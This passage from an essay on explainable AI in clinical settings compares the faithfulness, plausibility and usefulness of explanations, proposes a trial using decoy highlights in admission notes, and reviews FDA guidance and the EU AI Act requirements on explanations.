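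The "real" explanations are also a doubtful standard of faithfulness, because He and colleagues built medical rules into them. They first estimated each item's contribution with a method related to SHAP. They then penalised contributions that broke rules agreed with a panel of doctors, and repeated this until the panel was satisfied. Agreement between the top ten items and the experts' choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

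In one example from He and colleagues, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and the blood glucose after lunch had gone up from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The first version of the explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. Medically it should raise the dose, so He and colleagues called the explanation wrong and added a rule, after which the explanation showed an increase. But the combination may in fact have lowered the model's recommended dose. In that case, the first explanation was correct, and the rule hid a dangerous fault in the model. Changing those two values and rerunning the model would have shown which explanation was right.

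The outcome measure is also hard to interpret, because He and colleagues scored benefit by combining the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A lower score could mean that the clinicians chose worse doses, or that an absurd list reasonably made them less confident. The experiment had only eight clinicians and ten cases, so it is best treated as a template for a larger one.

### Validating the model instead of explaining each case

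Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had already argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They argued that hospitals should instead rely on thorough validation, testing the model on patients from the hospital that built it and from others. Someone who sees a highlighted region has to guess what about it affected the model's output, and will tend to assume it was something sensible whether or not it was.

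Explanations can still help people study how a model behaves over many cases, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) cautions against a rule requiring explanations. Many of the medical devices that American regulators have authorised use models that nobody can interpret directly, so such a rule would in practice require explanations made after the fact.

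The *JAMA* trial, published two years later, largely supports them. Heatmaps did little to help clinicians who were given a model biased by age, whereas testing that model on patients over 80 without pneumonia would have quickly exposed the fault. But validation finds only the faults that its test patients reveal. For example, a model that relies on chaplain visits could pass validation at every hospital that has a chaplain. A doctor also can't tell from accuracy figures whether to follow a particular prediction.

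Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a hospital can require both validation and explanation rather than choosing between them. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, so explanations are useful for discarding implausible models before a trial begins. In their view, if people misread explanations, they should be trained to read them. They compare explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse but few people think statistics should abandon.

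Cinà and colleagues also respond to critics who ask why a model should have to meet a higher standard than drugs, since doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. They consider a model more like an X-ray machine than a drug. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, they point out, because a complex device can fail in ways that its user has to recognise.

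Their best argument for clinical text is that items such as a body mass index or a glucose reading have a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider at once whether they are good reasons for the prediction. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can tell what a model recognised in a highlighted patch of an image. The two experiments with deliberate faults fit this argument. Clinicians got little from heatmaps of bone density, but they reacted to named items with absurd effects on the insulin dose.

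This answers only half of the objection, because training helps with misreading but can't supply information that isn't on the screen. A doctor who reads "glucose" in an explanation can judge whether glucose is a good reason for the prediction, but can't see whether the model used it. Readability makes explanations easier to check against medical knowledge, but also more persuasive when they are false. Besides explanations and evidence of reliability, Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses a third option, Rudin's proposal to build models that are interpretable by design.

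### What clinicians' reactions can reveal

Clinicians' ratings of explanations measure plausibility, and they are a poor guide to whether the explanations improve decisions. In the chest X-ray study, people on average ranked written explanations first, ahead of text combined with heatmaps, even though the combination led to fewer errors when the model's suggestion was wrong. They also believed the model was 17% less accurate when it came with heatmaps than when the same model came with text. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a similar gap across 51 clinician evaluations of image explanations. Methods that highlight parts of an image often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions and on uncritical reliance on AI was less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts did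 better on both counts in several studies.

Researchers can learn more by making the explanation or the model wrong on purpose. In a planted-fault test, they train a model with a known shortcut and see whether clinicians who read its explanations notice it. Asking the clinicians directly helps, because diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome of the *JAMA* trial, can't distinguish those who missed the bias from those who suspected something but didn't know how to correct for it.

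In a shuffled control, the model stays the same, but some clinicians get false explanations of it. If they do as well as clinicians who get the genuine ones, any benefit from the explanations didn't come from information about the model. The false explanations have to make as much medical sense as the genuine ones, or the test will only show whether clinicians notice nonsense.

In forward simulation, clinicians predict what the model will do. Kayser and colleagues call this arguably the closest measure of whether people fully understand a model, but consider it of limited use in radiology, where predictions are subtle and explanations are specific to each finding. Notes are easier to work with because a researcher can delete a sentence. In the invented note, a clinician would see the risk of 0.82 and one of the two explanations, then predict the model's output for the same note without the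 chaplain's visit and the family meeting. Someone who had seen "intubated" and "lactate 6.1" would probably expect no change, but the output would fall to 0.41.

Clinicians can often guess a model's output from medical knowledge alone. Language models did the same in the study by Mayne and colleagues, where explanations taken from a different model gave most of the benefit. The test therefore needs cases in which the model's output departs from medical knowledge, and a group that sees no explanation.

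All of these methods first require experiments on the model to establish that an explanation is false. Clinicians' reactions can then show whether the false explanation convinces them.

### A trial with highlighted notes

The experiments on clinicians' decisions have mostly varied whether the model was right, and left open whether its explanations were faithful.

| Experiment | What people saw | Wrong predictions | What varied in the explanation |
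|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Case descriptions with X-rays | Yes, from deliberate bias | Heatmap or none |
| Kayser and colleagues | X-rays with patient context | Yes, 30% | Format and clinical correctness |
| Xu and colleagues | Photographs of skin | Yes, about a fifth | Format |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Short texts with scans | Yes, 20% to 35% | Format |
| He and colleagues | Tables of patient data | Not varied on purpose | Genuine or shuffled |

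Only the insulin experiment replaced explanations with false ones, and those were also implausible. A trial testing whether convincing but unfaithful explanations mislead clinicians would have to vary faithfulness while keeping plausibility constant.

Such a trial could use admission notes and a model that predicts a diagnosis, because a panel of experts can later determine what the patient had. For each note, the researchers would use removal tests to find two sets of words of equal length. Deleting the first set would lower the model's output far more than deleting random words does. The second set would be a decoy of medically relevant words whose removal barely changes the output. Other clinicians would rate both sets without knowing which was which, and the researchers would keep only the notes whose two sets received similar ratings.

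Participants would give their own diagnosis first and then see the model's, with the faithful highlights, the decoys or no highlights, assigned at random. All three groups would see the same predictions, perhaps half of them wrong, so that the researchers could count separately how often people followed good and bad advice. Each participant would also do a few forward simulations, guessing what the model would output after one sentence was deleted.

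Matching on plausibility leaves out the most dangerous cases, where the model relies on a shortcut, because a faithful highlight of a shortcut looks odd. The researchers would need a second set of notes to cover these cases. They would train the model to rely on an irrelevant phrase, such as the name of a ward, and confirm that it does. The faithful highlights would then mark the ward name and the decoys would mark symptoms, as in explanations B and A of the invented note, respectively.

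The trial would need to be large. If clinicians followed 45% of wrong predictions with decoys and 40% with faithful highlights, the researchers would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At ten judgements per clinician, each group would need at least 150 clinicians, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

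If people followed wrong predictions equally often with faithful and decoy highlights, even on the notes with the planted phrase, faithfulness would make little difference to doctors, though it may still matter to developers. If the decoys led to more errors on those notes, that would be direct evidence that convincing false explanations cause harm that true ones would have prevented.

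## Which standard fits which use

Coders, clinicians, developers and patients want different things from an explanation, so the three standards may not compete. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the choice between faithfulness and plausibility should depend on the use. A student who asks a language model for 5 factorial needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had memorised the answer. A doctor who gets advice from a model needs to know what produced it, even if the true reasons look strange.

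In their medical example, a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists the white blood cell count and serotonin level, and a physician accepts the prediction because these seem medically relevant. But the model actually relies on the day of the week of the appointment. Since the physician trusts the explanation and it appears to agree with medical knowledge, only an experiment on the model would show that the explanation is unfaithful. A neurologist might object even to the stated reasons, because doctors diagnose epilepsy mainly from accounts of the seizures and recordings of brain activity.

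Agarwal and colleagues argue from invented examples and report no experiment. They also treat healthcare as a single high-stakes use in which faithfulness is essential. This is too broad, because a billing coder and an intensive care doctor can be harmed by different errors. Their demand for faithfulness is also hard to enforce because, as they acknowledge, researchers have no agreed measure of it.

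| Use | Cost of a wrong explanation | Standard that detects the error |
|---|---|---|
| A coder checks a suggested code | Wasted time or a wrong bill | Agreement with medical knowledge |
| A clinician acts on a risk score | Wrong treatment, or a correct warning ignored | Faithfulness for the stated reasons, appropriate reliance for the decision |
| A developer looks for shortcuts | A faulty model goes into use | Faithfulness, then agreement with medical knowledge |
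| A patient or regulator asks for reasons | A wrong decision stands | Faithfulness |

### A coder checking a suggested code

Suppose a model suggests a code for acute kidney failure. If it highlights an irrelevant passage when the evidence is elsewhere in the note, the coder loses a few minutes. If it highlights "monitor for acute kidney failure", which mentions the condition without diagnosing it, a hurried coder may bill for a disease the patient never had.

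Comparing the highlights with the coding rules catches both errors. A removal test could miss the more expensive one, because the model may have relied on "monitor for acute kidney failure", which would make the highlight faithful. For this use, separating the purposes does settle which standard to apply.

Good highlights are enough only while a coder reads every passage. If the hospital lets the software submit codes without review, it needs to know how often the codes are right, which good highlights don't show. If the same wrong code keeps appearing, a developer has to find out why the model produces it.

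### A clinician acting on a risk score

Separating purposes helps least for clinicians, because they have several at once. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of death of 0.82 may use the explanation to decide what to examine. Agreement with medical knowledge is enough for that, since repeating a high lactate test is sensible whether or not the model used that result.

The doctor also has to decide how much the score should change their own estimate. Suppose they had put the risk of death at 50%, and scores this high are three times as common among patients who die as among patients who survive. If the score is independent of what the doctor already knows, the odds of death rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a risk of 75%. If the score comes from a chaplain's visit that staff arranged because they shared the doctor's fears, it adds little, and the estimate should stay near 50%. A false explanation could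 therefore wrongly shift the doctor's estimate by up to 25 percentage points.

Of the three standards, only faithfulness detects this error. But a faithful explanation doesn't help a doctor who can't interpret it, as with the heatmaps in Jabbour's trial, so the hospital also has to measure appropriate reliance. Before buying a tool, a hospital can use trust ratings to predict whether staff will ignore it.

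### A developer looking for shortcuts

A wrong explanation can mislead a developer in two ways. If the highlights leave out the chaplain's visit, the developer misses the fault and puts the model into use. If they wrongly mark the name of the ward as the cause, the developer may delete ward names from every training note and retrain the model without fixing the real fault.

Faithfulness tests can detect both errors, but recognising a chaplain's visit as a bad reason to predict a high risk takes medical knowledge. The developer should first find out what the model used and then ask whether it makes medical sense.

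*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for medical images, uses the opposite order. It scores an explanation method on four criteria. The framework comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but it is not FDA policy.

- Consistency: whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly.
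- Plausibility: their term for agreement with medical knowledge.
- Fidelity: their term for faithfulness.
- Usefulness: whether it helps clinicians do a task better or faster.

Plausibility and fidelity need separate scores. For example, a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of a scan matches no tumour, but it may correctly show how a flawed model tells sick patients from healthy ones.

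Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known location. They compared two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, and Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity. Part of the fidelity test removed the region each heatmap marked most strongly. That step may favour Ablation CAM, which makes its heatmaps by removing parts of the model. Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, which requires a study with medical professionals.

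Under the framework, a method must pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before clinicians assess it. This saves clinicians' time but could discard what a developer needs. For example, the heatmap of background information would fail on plausibility before anyone measured its fidelity. Lago and colleagues designed the framework for clinicians and set no pass marks, so developers could reasonably test fidelity before plausibility.

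The same criteria would suit clinical notes. For example, an evaluator could check consistency by replacing "SOB" with "shortness of breath" and seeing whether the highlights move.

### A patient or regulator asking for reasons

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who gets home nursing after discharge, and turns a patient down. The model rated her low-risk because her record was missing her earlier admissions, which were all at another hospital. But the reason given in her letter is that her blood tests were stable. If she knew the real reason, she could send the missing records. The letter gives her reason to ask for another blood test instead, which wouldn't change the decision.

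The letter makes medical sense, and the patient may well believe it. To detect the error, someone has to add the earlier admissions to the record and rerun the model. The hospital must also distinguish what produced the model's score from why its staff made the decision. If a nurse made the decision and barely looked at the score, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would explain the decision poorly.

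A regulator has to judge a model across many patients, and may learn more from test results than from individual explanations. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They found nine themes in the arguments, but no consensus and no trend over time. One camp puts accuracy first, and the other treats explainability as an ethical principle alongside patient autonomy and justice.

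Critics of the accuracy view reply that a model's results at one hospital may not carry over to the next. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it couldn't grade. Blackman and Veerapen answer that regulators and doctors can spot such weaknesses if developers are open about their data and testing. A doctor doesn't need an explanation of an individual output to compare a patient's age and ethnicity with those of the patients in the training data. Blackman and Veerapen add that many arguments for explainability wrongly assume that the model makes the decision alone.

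A description of the training data is useful for identifying patient groups missing from it. It is less useful for finding shortcuts, because it doesn't show which patterns the model learned. For example, a summary of the patients' ages and diagnoses would not mention chaplains.

### What American law requires

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, which can include discharge summaries. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

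The FDA issued its latest guidance on these conditions on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding. To meet the final condition, it recommends that developers describe these things in plain language:

- the intended users and patients
- the information the software needs
- the general method, such as statistical modelling or machine learning
- the data used to develop it
- the results of validation studies

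For each patient, the software should also show relevant information and point out anything missing or unexpected. The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to criteria in a treatment guideline.

When software applies a written guideline, a reason that a doctor can review is also faithful to the software, but the two can differ with a neural network that reads notes. A developer could describe the training data, report the accuracy and display medically relevant passages without establishing what determined the score. The guidance doesn't recommend removal tests or any other measure of faithfulness. Still, a developer who presented invented reasons as the "basis" of a recommendation would be in a weak position, because a doctor reviewing them would not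 be reviewing its actual basis.

The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) therefore classify two examples as devices: a sepsis alarm, and software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it for planning.

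If staff were meant to act immediately on the 0.82 in the invented note, the model would probably count as a device, even with better highlights. It could still go on the market, but under FDA oversight. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device. Billing software probably falls under a separate exemption for administrative support.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and clear, and cover accuracy and known risks. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't seem to require an explanation of every prediction.

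Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 comes closer to requiring faithfulness, because a false explanation can hide an anomaly. But it sets no test for explanations, and a doctor who is aware of automation bias may still be affected by it.

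Article 86 gives people who are subject to certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision. The letter about stable blood tests would not meet that requirement, because it would lead the patient to challenge the wrong thing.

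However, Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as employment, education and, in medicine, the triage of emergency patients. Medical devices usually count as high-risk under Annex I, which covers products with their own safety laws, so many clinical models fall outside Article 86. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the new right will probably also have limited practical effect alongside the similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

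The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the delay may not cover it. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also delayed, so it is unclear whether patients can use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

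Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. The industry group MedTech Europe had wanted manufacturers to follow only the device regulations, but the amendment kept medical technology under the high-risk requirements (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The Commission has separately proposed moving devices to another part of Annex I, and the law firm Osborne Clarke explains that those requirements would then no longer apply to them directly.

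Neither American nor European law explicitly requires developers to test whether an explanation is faithful. To meet the American condition, a developer must provide a basis that a professional can review. The European articles give a court more grounds to object to a false explanation, because they require that people be able to notice anomalies and interpret the output correctly.

### When one explanation has several readers

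Even a well-chosen standard can stop fitting if the explanations are later used for something else. Suppose a hospital buys a coding system trained on a dataset of marked evidence such as MDACE, and its highlights help coders find the right passages. Later the hospital displays the same highlights in the patient's record, beside a predicted risk of death. Doctors will read them as the reasons for the prediction, but nobody has tested whether they are.

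An evaluator who approves an explanation for coders can't control who reads it afterwards, which is a serious objection to choosing a standard by use. Better labelling could reduce the problem. Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard that lists an explanation method's scores, intended audience, task, limitations and known failures. This would help a hospital decide what to buy, but a doctor on a busy shift won't open it, so the most important part has to be on the screen.

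For the coding highlights, the label could be "These passages support the code. The model may not have used them." For an explanation that has passed a removal test, it could be "Without these words, the predicted risk falls from 0.82 to 0.41." An auditor can check that statement by rerunning the model. Developers should use a heading such as "Why the model predicted this" only for explanations they have tested this way. The label should stay with the highlights when another system copies them.

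Clinicians may ignore the labels. A hospital can easily test this by showing two groups of clinicians the same coding highlights, one group with the label and one without, and asking what would happen to the predicted risk if the highlighted words were deleted. If the label works, fewer people in the group that saw it will expect the risk to fall. If both groups give the same answers, the hospital should not show coding highlights next to risk scores.
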